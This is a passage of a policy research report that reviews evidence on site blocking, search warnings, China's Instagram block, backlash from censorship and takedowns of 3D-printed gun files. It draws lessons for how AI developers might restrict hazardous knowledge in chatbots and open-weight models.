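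The Pirate Bay block didn't produce a lasting rise in legal viewing, and it led some people to use other pirate sites and VPNs. It may still have reduced piracy a little. Among the heaviest users, monthly visits to The Pirate Bay fell from 231 to 12 per person, while visits to other torrent sites rose only from 80 to 103. Some of the missing visits may have gone to mirrors that the researchers didn't track, and people may have downloaded more per visit. A Dutch study that Danaher and colleagues cite found no lasting fall in total piracy after Dutch providers blocked the same site.

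Danaher and colleagues considered two reasons why blocking many sites worked better. It could have frightened people by making enforcement more visible, or it could have made piracy more trouble. A person who loses one site may already know another, but someone who loses 19 has to find an unfamiliar site, learn to use it and risk downloading malicious software. The 2013 results favour this second explanation. Fear should have reduced visits to both file hosts and torrent sites, but only visits to file hosts fell. Some of the blocked sites were directories of links to file hosts, so blocking them made files on those hosts harder to find.

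This argument is plausible but not conclusive. Heavy users were already visiting other torrent sites more often before the 2013 block, which makes the torrent result hard to interpret. In 2014 their use of other pirate sites was already declining, and the researchers make no claim about how much of the later fall the block caused. Legal alternatives also improved between the blocks, which may explain some of the difference between 2012 and the later years. Netflix launched in Britain only in January 2012, four months before the Pirate Bay block.

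Earlier cases fit the idea that a shutdown's effect depends on how much harder it makes piracy. When the authorities shut down Kino.to, a German site that linked to pirated films on other hosts, new sites replaced it and legal viewing did not rise. Megaupload stored the files itself, so its closure broke links on many other sites at once. One study found that the studios' digital revenue then rose by 6.5% to 8.5%, even though Lauinger and colleagues could still find dozens of copies of a typical title.

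Danaher and colleagues followed people for only three months after each block, and their research centre received the same film-industry gifts. Pirates have since had much longer to adapt. In *Binge, Bot, Repeat*, Gyawali, Kaur and colleagues (2026) studied 1,057 piracy channels on the messaging app Telegram and found 19,033 different titles. They argue that enforcement against websites helped to drive piracy there. Some channels advertise a backup for users to join in case Telegram removes the main one, and others send users through several channels before they reach the film. These detours sometimes fail, since 184 of 642 posts that sent people to another channel had links that no longer worked.

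### Legal substitutes

All these results depend on the legal alternatives. Someone who can't find a pirated film can usually watch it on a paid service with very little trouble. Suppose a film is worth £6 to a viewer, a legal copy costs £4, and a pirated copy takes £3 worth of time and risk. The viewer will switch to the legal copy once piracy takes more than £4 worth of time and risk. Without a legal copy, the viewer would keep pirating until that figure passed £6. When there is a good substitute, a fairly small increase in friction can therefore change what people do.

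For hazardous knowledge, the equivalent depends on why someone wants it. A biology student can learn how a virus causes disease without learning how to make it more dangerous. A vaccine researcher may need some of the sensitive details, which a developer could provide through a separate model open only to people whose identity and work it had checked. Neither would then have much reason to look for an unrestricted model. Fewer people with honest motives would build and share workarounds, so the restrictions could last longer.

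Someone who wants to release a pathogen has no lawful substitute, so friction alone has to stop them. That friction probably has to be much greater than the inconvenience that moves film viewers from piracy to Netflix. In the copyright studies, a measure also counts as a success if a modest share of users switches to legal services, even if the most committed pirates learn to use a VPN. With a biological weapon, a few equally committed people could account for most of the danger.

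## Search warnings and filtering for child abuse material

Search companies have a stronger claim to have reduced searches for child sexual abuse images than for any other material, even though there is no lawful version they could promote instead. They filtered the results and warned people who were searching, which goes further than Google's demotion of piracy sites.

Filtering makes material unavailable through one search engine, even to a determined user. A warning makes people less willing to look for the material, even if they could still find it. Much of the evidence does not separate the two effects.

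### The changes of 2013

In July 2013 the British prime minister, David Cameron, called on Google and Microsoft to stop their search engines from leading people to child abuse images. Both companies attended a summit at Downing Street that November. According to the government's communiqué, *Internet safety summit at Downing Street* (2013), Google had blocked such results for 100,000 different searches and would extend the change to 159 languages over six months. Microsoft had done the same on Bing and Yahoo for a list of terms from the National Crime Agency. Both companies also stopped their autocomplete features from suggesting such searches.

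People who typed certain terms now saw a warning about the consequences, with links to charities that could help them stop. Google attached warnings to 13,000 terms. *Google and Microsoft search blocks won't halt spread of online child abuse*, from IT Pro, reports that Microsoft had introduced a similar system on Bing in Britain in July. Microsoft (2013) said it had been strengthening its controls "since the summer".

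### How far searches fell

Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, used Google's published search statistics to track how searches changed afterwards. He compiled 72 English terms that people mostly used to look for child abuse material, and 100 terms for adult pornography as a comparison. Searches for the child abuse terms fell by 67% from July 2013, while searches for adult pornography held steady. On Yandex, a Russian search engine that had not introduced similar controls, searches for the same child abuse terms neither fell nor rose. Steel took the lack of a rise as a sign that people had not simply switched search engines.

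A fall this large is hard to dismiss, but its cause is less clear. It began in July, four months before Google announced its changes. Google may have started filtering early, or Cameron's speech and the headlines about it may have frightened people before Google Search had changed much.

Another possible cause is the news in June 2013 that US intelligence agencies were collecting data from American internet companies. *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014) contains a summary by Tucker, a professor at MIT's business school, of her study of this period. She found that US searches for terms that could get someone into trouble with the government fell by about 5% after the revelations. That is far less than 67%, though people committing a serious crime may have been much more afraid than the average searcher. The comparison with Yandex cannot show whether fear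 of surveillance was a cause, because anyone worried about American surveillance had less reason to avoid a Russian company.

Counting queries also has limits. About 20% of the most popular terms changed between 2009 and 2014, and Steel built his list outward from older terms, so someone who switched to an unrelated code word would look the same as someone who had stopped. People who find nothing also have little reason to search many more times, so the number of queries can fall further than the number of people searching. Steel acknowledged that some people might have moved to file-sharing networks or anonymous parts of the internet, which search statistics do not cover.

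### Warnings without filtering

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of deterrence from that of unavailability. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime-prevention programmes, reviewed two experiments that Australian researchers ran on a bodybuilding website they had built for them. The site carried fake advertisements for pornography. One promised legal pornography with young-looking adults, because the researchers could not, for legal and ethical reasons, offer anything illegal. The other promised free pornography to men who uploaded sexual images of women.

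Some of the men who clicked went straight to the advertised site's entrance page, while others saw a warning first. The researchers counted how many in each group tried to enter. The warning did not block entry, so any difference came from the message alone. *CrimeSolutions* focused on one message from each experiment. A third experiment, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, also tested messages that offered help instead of threatening punishment.

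| Advertised site and warning | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Legal pornography, possible arrest | 73% | 48% |
| Image swapping, sharing images of minors is a crime | 60% | 43% |
| Legal pornography, punishment or help | About 75% | 35–47% |

These studies show most clearly that a warning alone can deter people. But each group had only about 100 to 180 men, and the studies used legal material as a stand-in. A man who clicks on an advertisement while reading about weightlifting is probably easier to deter than one who has searched for child abuse images.

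### Google's revised warning

Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, studied people who had made such searches. Three of the researchers worked at Google, which supplied the search logs. Google shows a warning in a box above the results. In late 2024, it appeared for about 20 million searches a month, including some by people looking for news stories. The old warning told people that the material was illegal and directed them mainly to hotlines for reporting it. Ten outside experts helped Google design a new one, which emphasised the consequences for the searcher and offered confidential help.

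Google introduced the new warning in eleven regions on 12 February 2025. The main analysis covered nine of them, leaving out South Korea, where Google had found no suitable helpline, and the United Kingdom, which already had a link to one. For comparison, the researchers used Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, where Google filtered the results but showed no warning in the local languages studied. They sampled about 697,000 search sessions from the nine regions and 372,000 from the comparison countries, between January and May. They checked whether each session included another search for child abuse material after the first.

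The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. In its simplest form, it is:

Effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A is the share of sessions with a further search in the countries that got the new warning, and B is the share in the comparison countries. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the launch. In an invented example, A falls from 40% to 34% and B falls from 40% to 38%. The estimated effect of the new warning is a fall of four percentage points, because two of the six would probably have happened anyway. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the new warning.

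The estimated fall was 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0), or about 38 fewer sessions per thousand that included another such search. When the researchers used only European countries, the fall was 5.6 points. They abandoned a third comparison, between languages within the same countries, because the trends had already differed before the launch. The main groups passed the same check for differing trends, but it used only three weeks of data from before the launch.

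News events also distorted the figures. In the fifth week after the launch, a former Danish politician's arrest probably led many people in Denmark to search once about the case. In the data, they looked like people who had searched for abuse material once and stopped, which made the new warning seem less effective by comparison.

The study measures the effect of replacing the old warning with the new one. It doesn't show what would happen if Google removed the warning altogether. The comparison countries had no warning in either period, but the subtraction cancels any constant difference between them and the other countries. The full effect of having a warning could be much larger than 3.8 points.

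Users clicked a link to help in only 0.73% of sessions in the nine regions. In the United Kingdom, where the old warning already had such a link, the share rose from 0.5% in the month before the change to 1.7% in the month after. Five helplines also reported more website visitors immediately after the launch, from about one extra a day in Ireland to 58 in Germany, although the German estimate was imprecise.

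Google's logs end with the session, so a person who gave up for good looks the same in them as one who left Google for an anonymous browser, as Umbach and colleagues point out. The researchers could not measure displacement or tell whether anyone returned the next day.

### The Pornhub trial

Pornhub, a large legal pornography site, began showing a warning in the United Kingdom in 2021 when people searched for child abuse material. In March 2022 it added a chatbot that directed them to a helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined about 2.2 million sessions in which someone triggered the warning during one year of the trial. The warning appeared only once in almost 82% of those sessions.

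The Internet Watch Foundation's *Pioneering chatbot reduces searches for illegal sexual images of children* (2024) describes this as 82% of users, but the figure is a share of sessions. Pornhub tracked each session with a file stored in the browser, so a new device or private window started a new session. Someone who kept searching could therefore be counted as several people who each stopped after one warning. There was no data from before the warning was introduced, and many people might have searched only once without it. Pornhub also returned no results for these searches, so some people may have stopped because they found nothing.

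Comparing periods with and without the chatbot gives better evidence. In July 2021, before the chatbot, 0.101% of all searches triggered a warning. The share was 0.080% in July 2022, while the chatbot was running, and 0.088% in July 2023, when the site had switched it off for most of the month. This suggests a modest benefit, though the months are a year apart and the site had also changed the wording of its warning by 2023.

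Many people stayed on the site after the warning and watched legal videos, so some evidently accepted a substitute. In 5,637 sessions (about 0.25%), people kept searching despite repeated warnings. Few people sought help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 490 recorded visits to the helpline's website. Requests for information also declined over the trial, perhaps because the same people kept seeing the same message.

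### Why warnings might work

One explanation is that people who see a warning feel watched. They think someone has noticed what they typed, and they may worry about the police. Tucker's results support the idea that people search less when they feel watched. Wikipedia readers also became less likely to view certain sensitive topics after the 2013 surveillance revelations, according to *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of Wikipedia research.

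Fear of the police cannot be the whole explanation, because messages offering help also deterred people in the Australian experiments. Warnings may also interrupt an impulse. Criminologists who study situational crime prevention argue that even normally law-abiding people may offend when it is easy and seems anonymous. A message that fills the screen gives them a moment to reconsider. *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* reports that most of the offenders interviewed had never seen an online warning, and that those who had seen one ignored it or closed the page. Some people therefore carry on despite a warning, but the sample would not have included anyone whom a warning had stopped.

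Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, tested warnings on a search engine for Tor, a network that hides its users' identities and so makes threats of surveillance less believable. The search engine already blocked searches for child abuse material and showed a page offering help. After the researchers redesigned the page and varied its message, the share of warnings that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.7% to 15.7%. Messages about harm to children worked best. The share of searches that triggered a warning did not detectably change, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall. Searches for this material had already dropped by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024, after the search engine introduced its blocks and warnings.

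The law probably strengthens both filtering and warnings. Because this material is illegal almost everywhere, large companies have good reason to remove it, and people turned away by one service have few open alternatives. The threat of prosecution also adds risk to nearly every route, not just the one being filtered. Steel found that such searches remained relatively common on Google in Russia, where possession was then legal. But the same was true in Norway and Sweden, so differences in the law do not fully explain the pattern.

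### Warning someone who asks a model

Perceived surveillance could also deter people from asking a chatbot for hazardous knowledge if the developer runs the model on its own servers. Users often log in, and they know that the company can read what they type. Tucker's study found that people outside the United States also searched less for terms sensitive to governments, one of which was the name of a potential biological weapon. Some of those people were presumably students or researchers, so warnings about hazardous knowledge could discourage legitimate work in a way that warnings about child abuse images rarely do. The threat of surveillance would do little to deter people who run an open-weight model on a private computer, because nobody else sees their questions.

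A warning might stop someone who asks about a toxin out of idle curiosity or in a moment of anger. It is much less likely to stop someone building a weapon, which usually takes planning and many separate questions. That person has time to reconsider even without a warning, and would soon get used to seeing them.

The law helps least, because most of the science behind dangerous pathogens and weapons is legal to read. If one chatbot refuses a request, the user can turn to another source with little legal risk.

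Developers should also consider what users see when knowledge is missing. If a developer removes knowledge from the weights instead of suppressing the answer, the model may reply vaguely or wrongly. The user then gets no sign that anyone has noticed the question, and may try another model. A developer that runs its own service can also show a warning to keep some of the deterrent effect.

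## China's block of Instagram and the evidence on backlash

Warnings and blocks deter some people but can drive others to the material. A block may prompt people to find a way around it that also opens other forbidden sites. The best-documented case of this is China's sudden block of Instagram in 2014. A block may also draw attention to what it was meant to hide. This effect is more famous, but probably much rarer than people think.

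### What Instagram users did next

The Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, had blocked Twitter since 2009 but left Instagram open. On 29 September 2014, the third day of large sit-in protests in Hong Kong, the government blocked Instagram too, perhaps to stop photos of the protests from spreading. Political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts compared what mainland users did before and after the block.

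Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 Instagram posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. Anyone who still posted from there after the block must have been using a VPN or a similar tool. The average number of people in the sample posting each day fell 47%, from 6,368 to 3,376. They estimated that 8 to 16 million people kept using Instagram. That range is rough, because few users tag their location and the researchers had no direct count of Instagram's Chinese users.

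Many of these people had apparently just acquired a VPN. On 28 September, the app VPN Express was the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China, and a day later it was the sixth. Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, estimated that the block prompted millions of VPN downloads.

People who use a VPN to reach Instagram can also reach the other sites that China blocks. Downloads of the Twitter and Facebook apps peaked on the day of the block, and the rate of new Twitter sign-ups in China rose by more than 600%. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages rose by about 160,000 that day. Some of the largest increases were for pages on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, Communist Party leaders and the list of websites that China blocks. Wikipedia's figures cover readers worldwide, but these topics suggest that the extra views came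 from new VPN users, since long-time users had presumably read about them already.

### Habit or anger

Hobbs and Roberts named this the gateway effect. People look for a way to keep using a service they are used to, and the method they find also happens to give them access to other blocked material.

The simple model of friction from earlier in this report needs only one change to show how it works. A VPN has a fixed cost *K* in time and money, and it opens all the blocked sites at once. A person will get one if

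v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ > K

where each *v* is the value that the person places on one blocked site. Suppose *K* is $20, and someone values Twitter at $3 and the blocked Wikipedia pages at $2 (these numbers are invented). That person doesn't bother with a VPN. If the government then blocks Instagram, which the same person values at $30, the total rises to $35 and the VPN becomes worthwhile. Twitter and Wikipedia now take almost no extra effort. Someone who values Instagram at only $10 gives up on all three.

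The data fit this account fairly well. People who stayed on Instagram had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left. Almost 80% of the first accounts that new Twitter users followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. Only 1% of the newcomers' first ten tweets mentioned politics in Hong Kong, compared with 3% for established users, but the newcomers caught up by their second day.

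Another explanation is that people wanted news of the protests. Hobbs and Roberts argue against this because Twitter use barely rose during the first two days of protest and didn't jump in Hong Kong itself. The Hong Kong comparison is the weaker argument, because people there could already open Twitter and could see the protests for themselves. The celebrity accounts are better evidence for habit, though the researchers inferred motives from behaviour rather than asking people.

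Some of the effect lasted until at least 2017, when the dissident Liu Xiaobo died. About six times the usual number of people had joined Twitter in the week after the block, and about three times as many of them discussed his death as would be expected from an ordinary week's sign-ups. Each was therefore only about half as likely as a typical user to take part. The block had drawn in people with little interest in politics, but there were enough of them to enlarge the political conversation.

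The government also made VPNs harder to use. Providers began to report disruptions in November 2014, and a larger crackdown followed in January. Hobbs and Roberts could not establish whether the rush to VPNs had prompted the crackdown.

### How the Streisand effect differs

In May 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer for $50 million because his online archive of the California coast included a picture of her house. According to the court record quoted in Techdirt's *Twenty Years Ago Today*, people had downloaded the picture only six times before the suit, including twice by her own lawyers. *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015) reports that people downloaded it more than 420,000 times in the following month. A court dismissed the case that December, and the blogger Mike Masnick coined the term "Streisand effect" in 2005.

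Instagram lost about half its mainland users when China blocked it, whereas Streisand's lawsuit led far more people to look at what she wanted to hide. But use of Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia rose after the block, and the increase did not depend on anger or curiosity about censorship. A government that counted only Instagram users would have missed this increase and judged the block a success.

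The remedies also differ. Acting quietly can help avoid a Streisand effect, but it doesn't help with people who use Instagram every day, who will notice when it stops loading.

### Why most censorship draws little reaction

Roberts divides Chinese censorship into three methods. Fear means threatening people with punishment, which the government mostly reserves for journalists, activists and others with a large following. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach, as the firewall does. Flooding buries information under distractions, including an estimated 448 million social media posts a year that government workers write under false names.

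Friction deters most people most of the time. Surveys found that only 3% to 5% of urban residents in China used a VPN. People who knew they could get around the firewall but didn't mostly said they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much trouble. Very few said they were afraid. VPN users tended to be younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics.

Friction is also easy to miss. Only about half of urban internet users knew that the firewall existed, and someone who finds a dead link may blame a computer fault. People who notice censorship often get angry, and in Roberts's experiments, people who experienced it became less supportive of it afterwards. But most people don't notice it, so there is little anger to spread.

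In an interview with the Open Technology Fund, which supports tools for evading censorship, Hobbs and Roberts said a gateway effect is more likely when the block is sudden, people have few substitutes for what they have lost, the way around the block also works for other material, and people run little risk of punishment. The Instagram block met all four conditions. By contrast, China slowed Google for years before blocking it completely in 2014. Hobbs and Roberts suggest the slowdown may have been an attempt to wean people off it.

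Crises are another exception. Roberts reports that many more people used VPNs in the days after the 2015 explosion in the port city of Tianjin, when they badly wanted information.

A Streisand effect depends most on publicity. Jansen and Martin describe five ways censors try to limit outrage: hiding the censorship, discrediting the target, presenting events as harmless, using official procedures, and intimidating or rewarding the people involved. Whether the censorship backfires depends on how well these tactics work and how well the target fights back.

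Hiding censorship is risky if people discover it. In 2009 the trading company Trafigura obtained a British court order that stopped newspapers from reporting a question in Parliament about toxic waste, or the order itself. *The Guardian* reported only that it could not report a parliamentary question. Twitter users worked out the details overnight, and the company gave up by midday the next day.

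### How common backlash is

People retell stories like Trafigura's because the censor failed, so these stories are a poor guide to how often censorship backfires. *Exploring the Streisand Effect*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that writers keep reusing about ten examples, while nobody counts the many removals that pass unnoticed. *Censorship is Futile* (2014) also has too little evidence to support its general title, since it draws on censorship in only two countries, Pakistan and Turkey. Jansen and Martin accept that the powerful side usually wins.

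Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Book Bans in American Libraries*, studied 468 books that American school districts and public libraries had banned. They compared lending of these books with lending of similar books that had not been banned, using records from 38 states between January 2021 and June 2022. Lending of the 25 most frequently banned books rose by about 12% in the six months after the first ban. For the other 443, the estimated change was about 1%, too small to distinguish from zero.

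A researcher who looked only at the 25 famous books would have concluded that bans increase reading. Most of the others had been banned only in batches of eight or more, and they received less attention from newspapers and on Twitter. Within the top 25, the increase came entirely from books by less experienced authors, for which reading rose by about 25%. Readers may have learned about these books from the bans, while well-known authors had less to gain from the publicity.

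The bans were also local, so people in other districts could borrow the books as easily as before, and lending rose by 11% even in states with no bans. A nationwide ban might have had a very different result. The records did not identify individual libraries, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues could not tell whether children read the books less in places that had removed them.

*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examines a harsher measure, banning influencers from major social networks. It covers 165 bans of 101 influencers and compares them with influencers whom the networks banned later. Attention rose in the month of the ban and then declined. After 12 months, Google searches for the banned influencers were 63% lower than expected from the comparison (95% confidence interval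 46% to 75%), and views of their Wikipedia pages were 43% lower (24% to 57%).

The researchers found these bans through Reddit posts, so the sample favours bans that people were already talking about. If publicity normally led to lasting backlash, that backlash should have appeared in this sample. The initial rise in attention may not be a reaction to the bans, because it started before them, probably because of whatever the influencer had done.

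Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the true effect of a ban is at least as large as their estimate, because the scandal behind it would only have increased attention to the influencer. But an influencer could also lose fans and invitations over a scandal, and so get less attention. Bans also stop influencers from posting new material to the audience they had built, whereas a file or a recipe stays useful without new material.

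The Instagram block had a gateway effect because so many people were in the habit of using Instagram and wanted to continue. But bans on influencers reduced attention more for those who had been prominent a year earlier. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conjecture that bans mainly remove casual attention from people who come across an influencer by chance, while dedicated followers look elsewhere. When Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, its users' overall activity on fringe sites did not fall.

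Other evidence also suggests that attention usually fades or never rises. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) found that searches for the harassment forum Kiwi Farms rose sevenfold after a company stopped protecting the site from cyberattacks, then dropped sharply within days. Xue and colleagues found no general increase in attention to people whose delisted links had been republished by newspapers. These findings don't establish what percentage of removals backfire, but they suggest that lasting backlash is the exception.

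### Users whom a model refuses

These studies are about websites, books and people, so applying them to AI models requires inference. The closest equivalent to installing a VPN is learning to run an open-weight model without safeguards. This table compares the two cases on the four conditions for a gateway effect.

| Condition | Instagram in 2014 (observed) | A chatbot that refuses (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
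| Sudden loss | Access ended in a day | Likely if an existing service withdraws something, unlikely if a new model never offered it |
| Few substitutes | No close Chinese equivalent | Depends on whether other mainstream chatbots also refuse |
| Way around opens other things | A VPN opens every blocked site | An unrestricted model answers on any subject it has learned |
| Little risk of punishment | China did not punish VPN users | Probably true where running such a model is legal |

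Very few people ask about dangerous pathogens every day, so a narrow restriction would probably send few users elsewhere. A broad restriction is more worrying. If a popular chatbot suddenly stopped writing erotic fiction or helping with ordinary computer security, many people with harmless aims would look for an unrestricted model and publish guides to it, which someone with worse aims could also use. Developers therefore have a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to avoid refusing harmless requests.

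A VPN gives access to pages that already exist, whereas an unrestricted model can supply only what it has learned or can look up. People who switch to an open-weight model for fiction will not get hazardous knowledge from the model itself if its developer has kept that knowledge out of the weights.

### Whether naming a topic advertises it

*Exploring the Streisand Effect* gives three reasons why censorship attracts attention: conflict is interesting, coercion offends people, and the effort to hide something suggests that it is worth having. The third is the most relevant to hazardous knowledge. The essay also argues that a small, expert audience can matter more than the general public. When a diving company sued the owners of a popular scuba forum over claims that its equipment was unsafe, the case became well known among divers without becoming national news. A rise in interest among a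 few capable people could be dangerous even if it never showed up in Google's search figures.

How much a removal reveals probably depends on how precisely the developer describes it. Announcing in general terms that knowledge about biological weapons was removed reveals almost nothing, but publishing a forget set that lists particular papers would show people which ones to read, much as a newspaper's list of delisted links helps people find the articles. Developers could publish the broad categories and show the exact list only to outside reviewers who agree to keep it confidential.

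Saying nothing about a restriction would attract the least attention, and Roberts's findings suggest that people seldom resent restrictions they don't notice. But a student or doctor who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or had been restricted.

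## The takedown of 3D-printed gun files

Gun files for 3D printers are closer to hazardous knowledge than pirated films or blocked social networks are. In May 2013, the US State Department told the organisation Defense Distributed to withdraw its files for making a gun on a 3D printer. Other people kept copies online throughout the legal fight that followed. But a person needed more than a file to make a working gun.

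### The order of May 2013

Defense Distributed, founded by law student Cody Wilson, began posting files for gun parts in 2012. Thingiverse, a site for sharing printable designs, banned such files that year, and Defense Distributed's own site hosted designs that Thingiverse had rejected, according to Smithsonian magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet* (2013). In May 2013 the site added files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in about two days, the technology news site Motherboard reported at the time.

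On 8 May the State Department told Defense Distributed to remove the files from public access while officials decided whether export controls applied to them. Wilson took them off his servers, but said that removing them from public access altogether "might be an impossible standard". The Pirate Bay, which British internet providers had blocked a year earlier, offered to host them. The files were still on sites like it more than three years later, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (Davis, 2016).

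The first 100,000 downloads came before the order, so they can't have been a reaction to it. Judge Jones, who dissented from Davis's opinion, put the total in the hundreds of thousands but did not say how many came after the order. The case is therefore weak evidence of a Streisand effect, even though the dispute kept the gun in the news for years.

### Export control as a takedown power

Americans could legally share these files with each other, so the State Department relied on the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The act lets the government control exports of officially listed weapons and of technical data, such as plans and instructions for making them. The department's regulations treated disclosing that data to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Foreigners can download anything on the open internet, so the department argued that posting a file there was an export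 and needed approval in advance.

The penalties included fines of more than a million dollars and up to 20 years in prison. Jones pointed out that the department had never used these controls against an internet posting in nearly 40 years. The regulations exempted information that was already public, for example in libraries and bookshops, but the department maintained that nobody could make technical data public without its approval. Jones considered this a prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication, which American courts rarely allow.

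Defense Distributed asked the department to rule on its files. Applicants can ask for faster treatment if they have no decision after 45 days, but the department took nearly two years. It decided that most of the files needed a licence, but only after Defense Distributed had sued in 2015.

Defense Distributed asked the courts to suspend the restriction while the case continued, arguing that it was absurd because anyone could already get the files from The Pirate Bay. The appeals court refused in September 2016, and treated the files' continued availability as a reason to keep the restriction. Davis reasoned that wrongly keeping it would deprive the organisation of its rights for a time, whereas wrongly lifting it would let the organisation post new files that "would remain online essentially forever". The court did not decide whether the restriction was constitutional.

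Both sides had a point. The order did little to stop people from getting the Liberator, but Defense Distributed had posted no new files since receiving it. That delay may be the order's clearest achievement, although other designers could still post their own files. Jones thought the court had given too little weight to the harm to Defense Distributed, which by then had been unable to publish for more than three years.

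### The 2018 settlement and the new copies

In April 2018 the government was still telling the court that these exports could threaten national security, but later that month it reached a settlement that let Defense Distributed publish. The agreement contained no findings that could explain the change, according to a federal judge in Seattle (Lasnik, 2018, *State of Washington v. United States Department of State*).

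The State Department lifted the restriction on 27 July, and Defense Distributed posted its files again that day. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued three days later. On 31 July Lasnik temporarily restored the restriction, mainly because the department had not given Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. Defense Distributed took the files down. *Those Banned 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Now Available on Another Site* (Meyer, 2018) reported that within two days gun rights activists were distributing the files from another website. The judge's order was addressed to the State Department and could not be used to recall copies that other people already had.

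In August Lasnik extended the block and answered the argument that the files were already online. He doubted that nine files in "dark or remote recesses of the internet" were as easy to get as files on Defense Distributed's own site. This argument about friction is plausible, but he had no measurements of how hard the copies were to find, and Meyer had found the activists' site easy to locate. Lasnik's stronger point was that many files had not yet been released, including some that nobody had designed yet.

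The restriction also left a slower route open. The files could still travel by post or email within the United States, and from August to November 2018 Defense Distributed mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. Krause (2026) recounts this in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a ruling on a separate dispute. Buyers had to place an order and wait for delivery, which was more trouble than an anonymous download but hardly a barrier to anyone serious.

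### The law since 2020

In 2020 the federal government moved to transfer control of these files from the State Department to the Commerce Department. A court order delayed the transfer until 26 May 2021, according to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021). States that opposed the transfer argued that it "would effectively deregulate" the files, because Commerce does not generally control published information, as the gun control group Everytown explains in *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*.

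Commerce did keep an exception for guns. Under the rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a file for producing a firearm remains under export control if someone posts it online in a form that is ready for a machine to use. Commerce's guidance also covers files that software can convert to that form with little or no further work. Anyone posting such a file needs a licence first. The rule therefore depends partly on how much work the user still has to do, which is a better guide to danger than whether the file concerns guns.

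New Jersey went further in November 2018, making it a crime to give anyone in the state without a manufacturer's licence files that can program a printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed has been publishing online again since 2020, but it now refuses visitors outside the United States and visitors in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence.

In February 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against Defense Distributed's free-speech challenge to the New Jersey law. Judge Krause rejected the argument that all computer code is speech. Under the ruling, the First Amendment's protection for speech does not cover code with a purely functional purpose, but it may cover other code, depending on what the code does, who uses it and what it communicates to them. The court upheld the dismissal of the case without deciding whether the files were speech, because Defense Distributed had not explained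 them well enough for the court to tell.

The same court refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed then asked the US Supreme Court to decide when the First Amendment covers code (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). By early December, the justices had not said whether they would take the case.

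Other measures apply to the gun or the printer instead of the file. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that a 1968 gun control law lets the government regulate kits for assembling guns at home, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group that supported the outcome. In August 2026 a Texas judge ruled that a federal restriction on such kits violated the constitutional right to bear arms, according to Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*. The judge barred the government from enforcing the challenged provisions against Defense Distributed and members of an allied gun rights group, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). The rulings don't directly conflict, since the first was about the meaning of a statute and the second was about a constitutional limit.

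New York passed a law in May 2026 that could require 3D printers to block the printing of guns. Lieb (2026) describes the plan in an Associated Press report, *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*. Software would compare each design with a library of gun parts and reject close matches. The requirement would start in 2029 at the earliest, and later if an expert panel finds that the technology isn't ready. California was considering a similar bill.

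Unlike a takedown, this approach could catch a banned design wherever the user found it. But the head of a 3D printing trade association that supports the legislation told Lieb that the approach would not work, because criminals would alter their designs or print them elsewhere. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that stricter matching would also block harmless objects such as pipes and wall hooks. A company that sells shape-matching software said the technology was ready.

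### What a file did not supply

The judges disagreed about how easily people could make a gun from the files. Davis wrote that virtually anyone with a printer could do it, while Jones wrote that a person also needed the right equipment and know-how. Early reports fit Jones's view better. In the first days, Motherboard found no sign that the people who had downloaded the Liberator were printing it. Lasnik wrote that the instability and inaccuracy of printed guns endangered users and bystanders, and Meyer described the guns as very dangerous to the person firing. The number of downloads is therefore a very poor estimate of the number of working guns.

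The earlier model of friction included only the effort of reaching information. Here a person also has to buy a printer and materials and learn to use them. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | Cost of getting a design | Cost of printer, materials and skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has published a design | $20,000 | $3,000 | $23,000 |
| A well-known site offers one | $1 | $3,000 | $3,001 |
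| Only obscure sites have copies | $20 | $3,000 | $3,020 |
| Only obscure sites have copies, but printing is cheap | $20 | $500 | $520 |

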